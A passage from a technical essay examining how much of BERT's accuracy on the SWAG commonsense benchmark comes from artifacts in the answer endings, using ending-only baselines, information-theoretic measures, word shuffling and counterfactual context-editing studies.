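On SWAG, BERT-Large scored 49.8 points above chance without the context and 61.7 with it, so it kept 80.7% of its above-chance accuracy. The BERT model tested by Trichelair and colleagues scored 45.0 and 55.9 points above chance, and so kept 80.5%. The two groups probably used models of different sizes. Their close agreement suggests that the figure of about four fifths doesn't depend on the details of one group's set-up, although there are only two results.

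Trichelair and colleagues concluded that SWAG "may not be well-suited" to evaluating common sense. They called the origin of the endings a threat to *internal validity*, meaning that the result might instead be explained by the system telling human text from machine text. They also thought the remaining 10.9 points showed "some 'understanding' of the described situation".

The conclusion about SWAG is well supported, but the 10.9-point gap isn't enough to support the one about understanding. The gap shows that the context helped, but a context can help in shallow ways. In one question from the SWAG paper, the context is "He is up a tree. Someone", and ESIM with ELMo gave 97% of its probability to "stands underneath the tree". The other endings mention a pool table, a flower and some cereal, so matching the word "tree" is enough to answer the question. Zellers and colleagues noted that models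 can do decently well by finding such alignments between the two sentences.

The share recovered also depends on how good the full-input model is. Given only the second sentence, ESIM and the LSTM, both with ELMo, scored 45.7% and 46.7%, but ESIM recovered 61% of its above-chance accuracy and the LSTM 85%. The clues in the endings were the same for both, so the LSTM's share is higher mainly because it used the context poorly and scored only 50.6% with the full input. A high share can therefore mean that a dataset has strong artifacts, that a model uses the context poorly, or both. BERT-Large's full-input score is close to that of people, so strong artifacts are the better explanation for its share.

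### Which questions the two models get right

The two accuracies don't show that 81% of BERT's correct answers came from artifacts. One reason is that they give only the number of questions each model got right, not whether both models got the same questions right.

BERT-Large answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the context and 74.8% without it. These totals limit how many questions only the full-input model could have got right. The share is at least 11.9%, the difference between the two scores, and at most 25.2%, the share that the ending-only model got wrong. The table shows what the results would be at each limit.

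| Outcome | Greatest possible overlap (%) | Smallest possible overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| Only the full-input model right | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| Only the ending-only model right | 0 | 13.3 |
| Neither right | 13.3 | 0 |

On a validation set of about 20,000 questions, the context could have turned a wrong answer into a right one on between 2,400 and 5,000. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the model with context would correctly answer 86.7% of the 25.2% of questions that the ending-only model missed, or 21.8% of the set. Some questions are probably hard for both models, which would lower that share. For the BERT of Trichelair and colleagues, the corresponding range is 10.9% to 30.0% of the set. An exact count would require both models' answers to each question.

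Even an exact count would not show how the full-input model reached its answers. When both models get a question right, the full-input model may have used the same clue as the ending-only model, or it may have worked out the answer from the scene. The ending-only test shows that a shortcut was available, but finding out whether the full-input model used it requires other experiments.

### A know-or-guess estimate

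Some of the ending-only model's right answers are also just luck. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that each question belongs to one of two kinds. Either its endings give the answer away, and the ending-only model is certain to get it right, or they reveal nothing, and the model picks one of the four at random. If *k* is the share of questions that give themselves away, then

ending-only accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

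An accuracy of 0.748 gives *k* = (0.748 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.664. By this estimate, BERT-Large can answer about 66% of SWAG questions from the endings alone, without guessing.

Now suppose that the full-input model also gets all of those questions right, and let *r* be its accuracy on the rest:

full-input accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*

This makes *r* equal to (0.867 − 0.664)/0.336 = 0.604. So on questions where the endings alone don't help, BERT-Large with the context would be right about 60% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below its overall accuracy of 86.7%.

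| Model | Share recovered (%) | Questions that give themselves away (%) | Full-input accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 61 | 28 | 44 |
| BERT, Trichelair and colleagues | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| BERT-Large | 81 | 66 | 60 |

The last column compares the models on different questions. "The rest" is the set of questions that a given kind of model cannot answer from the endings alone, so BERT-Large's set is smaller than ESIM's and probably harder.

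The estimate also makes the share recovered easier to interpret. If the full-input model also either identifies the answer or guesses at random, it identifies (0.867 − 0.25)/0.75, or 82.3%, of the answers without guessing. The 66.4% of questions that can be answered from their endings alone are 81% of those. Under these assumptions, about four fifths of the questions that BERT-Large can answer with the context can also be answered without it. This doesn't show how the full-input model answered them.

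Each assumption is a simplification, and some affect the results more than others. Real models can sometimes narrow down the endings without being certain of the answer. An ending-only model may be able to reject one distractor but have no preference among the other three endings. If that were true of every question it couldn't answer with certainty, the share it could answer with certainty would be 62% instead of 66%. If it could always reject two distractors, that share would fall to 50%, and the full-input model would be right on 74% of the other questions, where guessing between the two remaining endings would be right half the time.

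The full-input model may also miss some of the questions that can be answered from the endings alone, for example because a word in the context draws it toward a distractor. If it got only 95% of them right, its accuracy on the rest would have to be 70% to produce the same total. The 60% is therefore at the low end of the plausible values. Doubtful answer keys also make the 60% understate the model's understanding, since even a model that understood every scene would lose marks on questions where the found ending isn't clearly the best one.

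### Measuring the context's contribution in bits

Most of these difficulties arise because accuracy records only which ending the model ranked first, not the probability it gave the right one. Accuracy therefore can't show that the model has ruled out a distractor. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses a measure that takes these probabilities into account.

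*V* stands for a family of models, such as all the networks that fine-tuning BERT-Large could produce. The measure counts only the information that models in the family can use. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of an encrypted film review. In classical information theory, it contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original, but a model that cannot decrypt it can use none of that information.

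Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the input and ∅ an empty input. A model *f* gives the right answer a probability, *f*[*X*](*Y*). The definitions are

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Each *H* measures uncertainty in bits. If the right ending is equally likely to be in any of SWAG's four positions, a model with no input does best by giving each a probability of ¼, so *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. *I*ᵥ, the *V-usable information*, is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. To estimate it, researchers fine-tune a model, average −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer on held-out questions, and subtract that average from *H*ᵥ(*Y*).

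The quantity that matters for SWAG is how much the context adds for a model that already has the endings. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a formula for this kind of question while studying what the internal layers of language models encode. Applied to SWAG, it is

*I*ᵥ(context → *Y* | endings) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | endings) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | endings and context)

The ending-only model provides the first term, and the full-input model provides the second. Researchers who have run the ending-only test have already trained both models, so they only need to keep the probabilities.

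The formula conditions on the endings because a context is useless by itself. Knowing that a woman has sat down at a piano doesn't help to choose between positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 without reading the endings. Testing the context alone would give a value of zero bits, and subtracting the value of the endings would give a negative result. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about layers of a network. A layer that encoded only the facts a simpler baseline lacks would score below that baseline despite containing something new.

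SNLI provides a real example. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the premise alone gave BERT-Base almost no usable information about the label, averaging between −0.02 and 0.03 bits depending on the label. The hypothesis alone gave between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, and the two together gave between 1.06 and 1.31. Averaged over the three labels, which are about equally common, the hypothesis gave 0.57 bits and the pair gave 1.19. The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits once the model has the hypothesis, and slightly less than half of the usable information in SNLI is available without the premise.

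The SWAG papers report accuracies, not probabilities, so they don't provide the equivalent figures, but the know-or-guess assumptions allow a rough estimate. If a model has no uncertainty about the answers it knows and 2 bits of uncertainty about those it guesses, the endings carry 1.33 bits for BERT-Large and the endings and context together carry 1.65, so the context adds 0.32 bits. The endings' share is again 81%, which follows from the assumptions, but measured probabilities could give a different share.

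Measuring the context's contribution in bits can show an effect that accuracy misses. In an invented example, the ending-only model gives "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" a probability of 0.45, more than any other ending, and the full-input model gives it 0.90. Both models choose the right answer, so the context adds nothing to accuracy. But it contributes log₂(0.90/0.45) = 1 bit, half the uncertainty in a choice between four equally likely endings. Ethayarajh and colleagues score individual items this way with *pointwise V-information*, which is negative if the extra input makes the right answer look less likely. Such scores would show which SWAG questions the context helped the model answer, and on which it lowered the probability of the right answer.

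Overtrained models tend to assign probabilities that are too confident. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes, usable information on the test set fell to its lowest level by the end, while accuracy dropped only slightly from its peak. Comparing the probabilities of an ending-only model and a full-input model is therefore fair only if neither has trained for too long.

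The measure also counts only what the context adds to the endings. If the right ending is recognisable by its style and is also the only sensible thing to do next, the ending-only model is already almost certain of the answer. The context can then add almost nothing, and the measure gives the same result whether the full-input model relied on the style, the scene or both.

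## What in the endings gives the answer away

BERT-Large picked the right ending 74.8% of the time without seeing the context, even though SWAG's distractors had already passed a style filter and a human check. It could have recognized machine-written endings by repeated words, odd word choices, broken grammar, and a narrower range of phrases than people use. It could also have ruled out events that would be implausible in any context, such as someone who "rides a horse using a hose".

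How to interpret the 74.8% depends on which cue the model uses. A model that relies on the fingerprint has learned something about the LSTM that wrote the distractors, which is useless anywhere else, whereas one that rejects the hose seems to have learned something about horses. Knowing about horses is arguably common sense, but it isn't the inference from context that SWAG was meant to test.

People and classifiers differ in how well they notice errors of sense and unnatural word frequencies. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019), GPT-2, a later model than SWAG's LSTM, wrote passages of 192 word pieces, and university students and a fine-tuned BERT tried to tell them from human writing. When GPT-2 could choose only among its 40 most probable next words, it made few errors of sense, and the students were right 64% of the time.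 BERT was right 88% of the time, and a classifier that only counted words was right 79% of the time, because the passages overused common words. When GPT-2 could choose any word, people could see its errors more easily, but its vocabulary was closer to that of human writing. The students improved to 71%, while BERT fell to 79% and the word counter to 59%.

SWAG's machine-written endings have at most 25 words, so they give a classifier less evidence. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely only on human judgment of SWAG's distractors, because one that looks fine to a person may contain patterns a classifier can detect.

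### Sorting real distractors

The table sorts the distractors of four published questions, the piñata question from Trichelair and colleagues and the other three from Zellers and colleagues. In the correct endings, the piñata falls on the ground, a man frying eggs moves the pan around, a freshly dried dog goes into a kennel, and a building stands behind some people leading camels. An ending has a visible fingerprint if a reader who knew English well but nothing about dough or kites could object to it.

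| Subject | Distractor | Signal without the context |
|---|---|---|
| The pinata | drops from the swings. | None obvious |
| The pinata | bounces bigger than a third. | Fingerprint: meaningless comparison |
| The pinata | slumps across his shoulder back. | Fingerprint: two nouns run together |
| He | drops the tiny pan onto a plate. | None obvious |
| He | stirs the dough into a kite. | Implausible event |
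| He | swirls the stir under the adhesive. | Both |
| The dog | washes her face with the shampoo. | Implausible event, given the subject |
| The dog | walks into frame and walks towards the dog. | Weak fingerprint: repetition |
| The dog | tried to cut her face, so she is trying to do something … | Fingerprint: repetition, change of tense |
| A building | is shown riding the camels. | Implausible event, given the subject |
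| A building | with a rifle is leading them. | Implausible event, given the subject |
| A building | is then shown for several clip. | Fingerprint: missing plural |

Ten of these twelve distractors have at least one visible signal, but researchers choose examples to make a point, so the proportion is weak evidence about SWAG as a whole. The pianist's three distractors, for instance, have neither signal. Each is a grammatical description of something that could easily happen, and a person needs the context to reject it.

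Three of the implausible events, such as a building riding a camel, are implausible only because of their subject. Only a model that reads the noun phrase can detect the problem.

Trichelair and colleagues also found repeated words and "other signatures" in the distractors when they looked through the data, but gave no count. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) counted typos and grammatical faults in HellaSwag, which Zellers and colleagues built in 2019 as SWAG's successor. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 validation questions, and checked a sample of its labels against human ones. About a third of the questions come from ActivityNet, which was also one of SWAG's sources. Of these, 54.6% had a typo or grammatical fault in at least one distractor, and 17.3% had one in the right ending.

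That difference is smaller than it looks, because each question has three distractors and only one right ending. If faults occur independently and about 23% of distractors are faulty, 54.6% of questions would have at least one faulty distractor. Bad grammar is therefore only a modest clue in this part of HellaSwag.

Implausibility looks like a much stronger cue. Gemini labelled at least one distractor as utterly implausible in 67.8% of the ActivityNet questions, and the right ending as illogical in only 4.2%. But Gemini was given the correct answer, which may have influenced its labels. The two labels also overlap. Chizhov and colleagues' example of an implausible distractor recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which is also a clear case of machine repetition. These rates are for HellaSwag, whose distractors were written by GPT, so the rates in SWAG could be quite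 different.

Implausible wrong options can give away the answer even when people wrote them. In the Ukrainian legal exam that Ovcharov studied, one wrong option says that a child under 14 may perform "various" everyday transactions, where the law says "minor" ones. Ovcharov tested whether models were just recognising text copied from statutes. A search for the options' opening words in 280,059 legal texts found the right answer only 12.8% of the time, and models that weren't shown the question did not do consistently better on answers copied word for word. Ovcharov concluded that models could identify the answer by how plausible the options were.

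### Common sense or word association

A model can reject an implausible event using only associations between words. For example, a language model can learn from text that "kite" is unlikely to follow "stirs the dough into a" without representing what happens to dough. A model that relies on these associations should fail when an impossible event is described in words that often occur together and a possible one is not.

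In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this with pretrained models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They paired odd but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones that stayed on topic, such as the same sentence with "brake" in place of "explorer". On 154 such English pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better. The same models were much more accurate when the possible sentence was typical and the impossible one used an unrelated word.

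These models were not fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, and the study covered only one kind of impossibility, a lifeless thing doing what only a living thing can. But SWAG contains that kind too. ESIM with ELMo, the best system when SWAG appeared, gave 91% of its probability to an ending in which a building rides the camels. The context mentions camels, so the ending was on topic. BERT-Large was a much better model, and its ending-only score may partly reflect knowledge of what can happen, but the score doesn't show how much.

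### What survives when the words are shuffled

Zellers and colleagues separated word choice from sentence structure by shuffling the words in each ending. They trained and tested BERT-Large on these shuffled endings, once with the context intact and once without it.

| Context | Words of each ending | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Given | In order | 86.7 |
| Given | Shuffled | Above 76.7 |
| Removed | In order | 74.8 |
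| Removed | Shuffled | 60.4 |

Given only the endings, with their words shuffled, BERT-Large still scored 35.4 points above chance, which is 71% of the 49.8 points it gained from intact endings alone. Shuffling removes most of the broken grammar in the table of distractors as a clue, because it makes the right ending just as ungrammatical. Sentence structure added another 14.4 points, but most of the signal was in the choice of words.

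If particular words marked an ending as machine-written, fastText should have found them, but it scored only 27% to 29% on SWAG without context. Adversarial filtering had removed most of the clues in individual words. BERT can also use combinations of words. "Dough" and "kite" are both ordinary, but finding both in one short ending is strange, whatever their order. BERT may also have partly worked out the original order, since only a few sensible sentences can be made from the same six or seven words.

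When a model relies on combinations of words, it is hardest to tell whether it has detected traces of the generator or an implausible event. "Dough" and "kite" may occur together because the LSTM mixes up topics, but they rarely occur together in human writing because people don't make kites from dough. Zellers and colleagues concluded that systems "primarily learn to detect distributional stylistic patterns". The experiment is better evidence that the patterns are distributional than that they are stylistic, because the distribution of words in human writing also reflects what happens in the world.

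With the context restored, BERT-Large gained at least 16.3 points on the shuffled endings, compared with 11.9 on the intact ones. Context can evidently help a model even when it cannot reliably tell who did what to whom. Zellers and colleagues took this to mean that BERT was largely matching words in the context with words in the ending.

Other classifiers also do well on scrambled text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell which of five chatbots had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, and a version trained on shuffled words was right 88.9% of the time. When they shuffled the letters, accuracy fell to 39.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models therefore differ largely in vocabulary, at least in replies much longer than a SWAG ending.

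A high score on shuffled text doesn't prove that a model is detecting signs of machine writing. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in the inputs to BERT classifiers on many tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. The classifiers could often rely on simple cues, such as emotional keywords or similar words in two sentences.

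Some tasks depend on word order. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Trichelair and colleagues studied alongside SWAG, includes a question in which a delivery truck zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast". The system has to decide what "it" refers to. When the words are shuffled, nothing shows which vehicle passed the other. Most SWAG questions evidently don't depend on such distinctions.

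### Filtering the endings of a better writer

Shuffling doesn't show where the clues came from, so Zellers and colleagues ran adversarial filtering again on ActivityNet captions, with BERT-Large as the discriminator in place of SWAG's four small models of style. They did this once with endings from SWAG's LSTM and once with endings from OpenAI's GPT, fine-tuned for the task. In each round, they started from a fresh copy of BERT and measured its accuracy on held-out questions with four endings, so chance was 25%.

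BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on the LSTM's endings but fell below 30% on GPT's. Both runs used the same source of captions and type of discriminator, so the difference came from the generator.

Filtering can't make up for a poor generator, because it only chooses among the endings the generator has produced. SWAG had 1,023 candidates for each context. If one in 100 could pass for a found ending, a context would have about ten such candidates, enough to fill all nine places in the filtered set. If only one in 10,000 could pass, about 90% of contexts would have none, and more rounds of filtering would only replace one recognisable ending with another.

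Retraining the discriminator makes it harder for generated endings to pass. An ending that BERT mistakes for a found one in one round can be part of its training data in the next. If many of the LSTM's endings share the feature that caused the mistake, BERT can learn to detect it. Eventually, only endings with no learnable difference from found endings still pass. With the same LSTM, SWAG's original filter got its discriminator close to chance because the discriminator's four small models couldn't represent the differences that BERT later found.

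However, GPT's result of under 30% reflects both fainter signs of machine writing and, probably, some questions without a clear answer. Before any human check, people chose the right ending on this part of the new data only 60% of the time. Some of GPT's endings were probably as good as the original ones, and no discriminator could have reliably rejected those.

A better generator also doesn't necessarily write the distractors that a person would. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared wrong answers that several current language models wrote for the same exam questions. The models' wrong answers were similar to one another but generally unlike the ones people had written.

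### The reasons people gave

In the SWAG paper's error analysis, five crowd workers compared the right ending with the one that ESIM with ELMo had wrongly chosen, and they preferred the right ending 94% of the time. The table lists all the reasons they gave.

| Reason | Meaning | Share of reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | The right ending is better in this context | 53.7 |
| Weirdness | The wrong ending is malformed in grammar or meaning | 18.1 |
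| Plausibility | The wrong ending is implausible in any context | 14.4 |
| Ambiguous | Both endings seem equally likely | 12.0 |
| Novelty | The wrong ending repeats what the context implies | 1.8 |

Weirdness is similar but not identical to the fingerprint. Workers saw the example "the man is getting out of the horse", which is grammatical but describes an impossible event. Together, weirdness and plausibility make up 32.5% of the reasons. The paper's other examples of ESIM's errors include similar flaws. In one, a man bends over a sink, and in the correct ending he sprays a small dog with a hose. ESIM assigned 90% probability to an ending in which he puts a rag in his mouth.

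Zellers and colleagues inferred that ESIM was already good at rejecting weird and implausible endings, since most of its remaining errors were situational. The percentages alone can't establish this, because the workers explained only ESIM's errors, which leaves nothing to compare the 32.5% with. If weird and implausible distractors were just as common among the questions ESIM got right, it had no special skill at rejecting them.

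The analysis does show that the endings held more clues for a stronger model to use, and BERT used at least some of them. ESIM with ELMo missed 40.9% of the validation questions with the context, while BERT-Large missed 25.2% without it. Even if BERT's errors were all on questions that ESIM also missed, BERT still got 38% of ESIM's errors right from the endings alone. The true share is probably higher, because the two models' errors are unlikely to overlap that completely, though some of BERT's correct answers were lucky guesses. BERT may therefore have found clues in endings that people rejected because of the scene.

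### Whether the human check put some of the signal back

In the final check, crowd workers removed gibberish, the most obvious sign of machine writing, which could have made the remaining machine-written endings harder to detect. But they also removed the machine-written endings that people found most convincing, which could have made the rest easier to detect.

Workers rated 57.5% of all the machine-written endings unlikely. If they rated every ending in their top two likely, removing those endings and the gibberish raised the share of unlikely endings to roughly 88%. The true share is probably lower, because a worker with few good choices might have ranked an unlikely ending second. When four distractors remained, dropping the most likely one would have raised the share again.

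However, the workers judged each ending with the context in view. An ending about a swimming pool is unlikely in a scene at a piano but plausible elsewhere, so keeping it doesn't help a model that sees only the endings. Only distractors that are implausible in any context help such a model, and the ratings don't separate these from distractors that are implausible only in the given context. Zellers and colleagues specifically tested for only one artifact after the check, ending length, and it was almost no help in picking the right answer.

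HellaSwag offers some indirect evidence. It put its distractors through several rounds of checking and, in each round, kept the three that workers liked least. On the ActivityNet questions, human accuracy rose from 60% to 94%. BERT-Large scored 25.5% before the checks and 51.7% on the finished test set. Part of that rise came from longer training, and part probably came from removing distractors that were as good as the right answer, which would help any competent model. The rest could come from clues in the endings that work without the context and that the workers' choices reintroduced. Testing BERT on the endings alone before and after the checks would help separate these explanations, but Zellers and colleagues don't report such a comparison for either dataset.

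## Whether a model that sees the context relies on the artifacts

BERT can find most of SWAG's right answers from the endings alone. It is tempting to conclude that it also answers this way when it has the context. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The endings alone predict the right answer.
2. A full-input model reads the endings too, so the same cues are available to it.
3. Training favours cues that are easy to learn.
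4. Therefore, the full-input model's score comes from the cues in the endings.

The ending-only test showed that the endings predict the answer. A full-input model also has access to these cues, because the input Devlin and colleagues designed for BERT includes every word of every ending. If the model gave the context no weight, it could compute the same scores as an ending-only model.

The claim about training needs more support, and some of the clearest comes from a different kind of benchmark. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied tests in which a language model, acting as a judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Two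 small models fine-tuned on these logs scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the judges without this training lost at most 9.

That cue was almost perfect, though, and SWAG's are not. The difference matters because of how BERT's training works. If the model gives the right ending a probability *p*, its loss on that question is −log *p*, and the pressure to raise the right ending's score *s* is

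−∂(−log *p*)/∂*s* = 1 − *p*

Before training, *p* is about 0.25 and the pressure is 0.75. If cues in the endings raise *p* to 0.95, the pressure falls to 0.05, and training on that question does little further to make the model use the context. But if the endings contain no such cues, the pressure stays high until the model learns something from the context. A model trained on SWAG should therefore learn to use both the cues and the context. This reasoning is approximate, because training on any question adjusts the same parameters.

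BERT-Large got at least 11.9% of all questions right only when it saw the context, so the endings alone don't explain its whole score. On the questions it gets right with or without the context, the cues in the endings and the context point to the same answer. To find out which one the model uses, researchers have to change the context so that the two point to different answers.

### Editing the context by hand

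Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for two inference datasets, SNLI and δ-SNLI, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. δ-SNLI tests *defeasible inference*, in which a system reads a premise, an uncertain hypothesis and a further sentence called an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating.

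RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and more pretraining, scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. On δ-SNLI, it scored 65% from the update alone and 82% with the full input.

Srikanth and Rudinger then chose 600 test items and rewrote the contexts so that a different label became correct. To find items likely to contain artifacts, they took only those that a partial-input RoBERTa or a full-input bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a girl in a pink hat walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. One of them made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76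 for δ-SNLI, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Right label before the edit | Right label after the edit | Full-input RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
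| δ-SNLI | Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| δ-SNLI | Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the same label before and after the edit, so it would have got every edited item wrong if it had got the original right. RoBERTa, without any training on edited items, averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items and about 75% on the others. The bag-of-words model scored 16% and 24.3%, worse than guessing. This is partly because many items were included on the basis that it had labelled the originals correctly. Its low scores still show that the edits didn't introduce obvious words that gave away the new labels.

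The artifacts may still have had some effect. RoBERTa's 73% on edited SNLI items is well below its usual 91%, although the new premises may also have been harder. The clearest sign of an effect is its 42% on neutral items that became entailments. There were only 50 such items, but the standard error is about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from the other results. This score contradicts Srikanth and Rudinger's statement that RoBERTa was consistently above 70%. RoBERTa may have learned to treat the purposes and other details that SNLI's crowd workers added as a sign of neutrality, even when the new premise confirmed them. Or it may just have often failed to detect that a premise supported every detail.

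Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples with artifacts. A person shown only part of each example would have to learn the artifacts, but a person shown whole examples might still learn to do the task properly.

### Swapping in unrelated contexts

Editing by hand limits a study to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test and applied it to ten datasets. For natural language inference, they took items that a full-input model had labelled as anything other than neutral, and replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They defined *attentiveness*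 as

attentiveness = answers that change / answers that were not neutral before the swap

and averaged it over five random replacements per item.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. Fine-tuned models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, models kept answering "entailment" or "contradiction" for roughly a fifth to a half of the unrelated premises. This is much less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's result, but the two studies used different datasets. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because, in the 50 cases they checked, the right label for a random premise was neutral only 70% of the time. SNLI's captions are so often about a man or a woman that two unrelated ones can seem to describe the same person.

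A strong partial-input baseline was a poor predictor of attentiveness. On the reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input beat guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models had attentiveness above 95%. Where the partial-input advantage was under 10 points, attentiveness was nearly always high.

Elazar and colleagues also trained T5-large on MultiNLI with extra items that paired hypotheses with random premises and were labelled "neutral". Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed at 89.3%. Two models can therefore have the same benchmark score but differ greatly in how much they rely on the hypothesis alone. Giving GPT-3 three examples of each label in its prompt, instead of none, improved its accuracy but lowered its attentiveness on MultiNLI from 92.9% to 62.0%. This supports the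 idea that labelled examples can teach a model shortcuts even when its parameters don't change.

High attentiveness doesn't prove understanding. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could score almost perfectly just by checking whether the two sentences share words, because a random premise rarely has much in common with the hypothesis.

Their test also can't be applied directly to SWAG, which has no equivalent of the neutral label. If the context of a question about a pianist is replaced with one about a swimming pool, one of the four endings still has to be the best. That may well be the found ending, especially if the others are malformed, so a model that keeps its answer might be right.

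### Shortcuts that need both parts

A low partial-input score is just as inconclusive, because a stronger model may find cues that a weaker one missed. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can also contain a trivial shortcut that no partial-input model could find.

Their example uses six code words, represented here by letters. The premise contains A, C or E, the hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

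| Premise | Hypothesis: B | Hypothesis: D | Hypothesis: F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, knowing one code word leaves all three labels equally likely, so a partial-input model can only guess. The two words together give all log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information about the label, so a model that reads both can memorise the table and score 100%. A dataset made up of these nine pairs would pass both a premise-only and a hypothesis-only test without requiring any reasoning.

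Feng and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in SNLI. They gave BERT the hypothesis and just one word from the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, but the model with "camera" correctly chose contradiction. In similar training items, a child in front of a camera was usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. It arguably reflects a fact about photographs, but the model still answered without seeing the rest of the premise.

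SWAG has shortcuts like this too, such as the word "tree" in the question about the man up a tree. Zellers and colleagues give another question as an example that needs real knowledge. An old man rides a small bumper car, and the right ending is that several people "get stuck with other bumper cars". Zellers and colleagues explain that bumper cars are tiny and don't drive on roads or work in parking lots, which rules out the other endings. But the right ending is the only one that mentions bumper cars. Even with this clue, ESIM with ELMo gave the right ending a probability of under 7%.

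Simple word matching does poorly on SWAG as a whole. One of the original baselines averaged the word vectors in each of two texts and learned which averages went together. It scored 31.4% with only the second sentence, split into noun phrase and ending, and 35.1% when it could compare the second sentence with the first. The 11.9 points that BERT-Large gained from the context could still come partly from more sophisticated matching, as its results on shuffled endings suggest.

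In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020), Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues tested this more directly. They first confirmed that a model using only the overlap between context and ending scored about 26% on SWAG, so ordinary SWAG questions don't reward picking the ending that repeats the context. They then replaced one wrong ending in each validation question with a near-copy of the context and tested models fine-tuned on SWAG. In one set of questions, they swapped the subject and object, so "Someone holds up a key" was followed by the wrong ending "a key holds up someone". In the other two sets, they replaced the first verb with its opposite or changed a name.

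| Model | Original questions (%) | Subject and object swapped (%) | Opposite verb (%) | Changed name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 81.1 | 27.7 | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| XLNet | 80.2 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 17.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 49.1 | 31.7 | 24.1 |

XLNet is another pretrained model from the same period. The set with changed names has only 190 questions, but the other two have thousands, and BERT's performance drops sharply on both. Moosavi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward endings that share words with the context, even though they don't learn this from SWAG's training questions.

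Part of the drop may also have occurred because the new distractors are human-written captions with one or two changes, so a model that had learned to recognise human writing would also tend to choose them. If that were the only cause, however, BERT should have chosen the near-copy and the found ending about half the time each and scored around 40%. Scores of 28% and below suggest that the near-copy's similarity to the context also made BERT more likely to choose it. Some of the new endings are also not clearly wrong, since people sitting in one caption may well be standing in the next.

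If Moosavi and colleagues are right, BERT did use the context on these questions, but badly. That counts against the claim that BERT relies on the endings alone, but it doesn't show that BERT understood the scene.

### How quickly BERT learned SWAG, and how well the skill transferred

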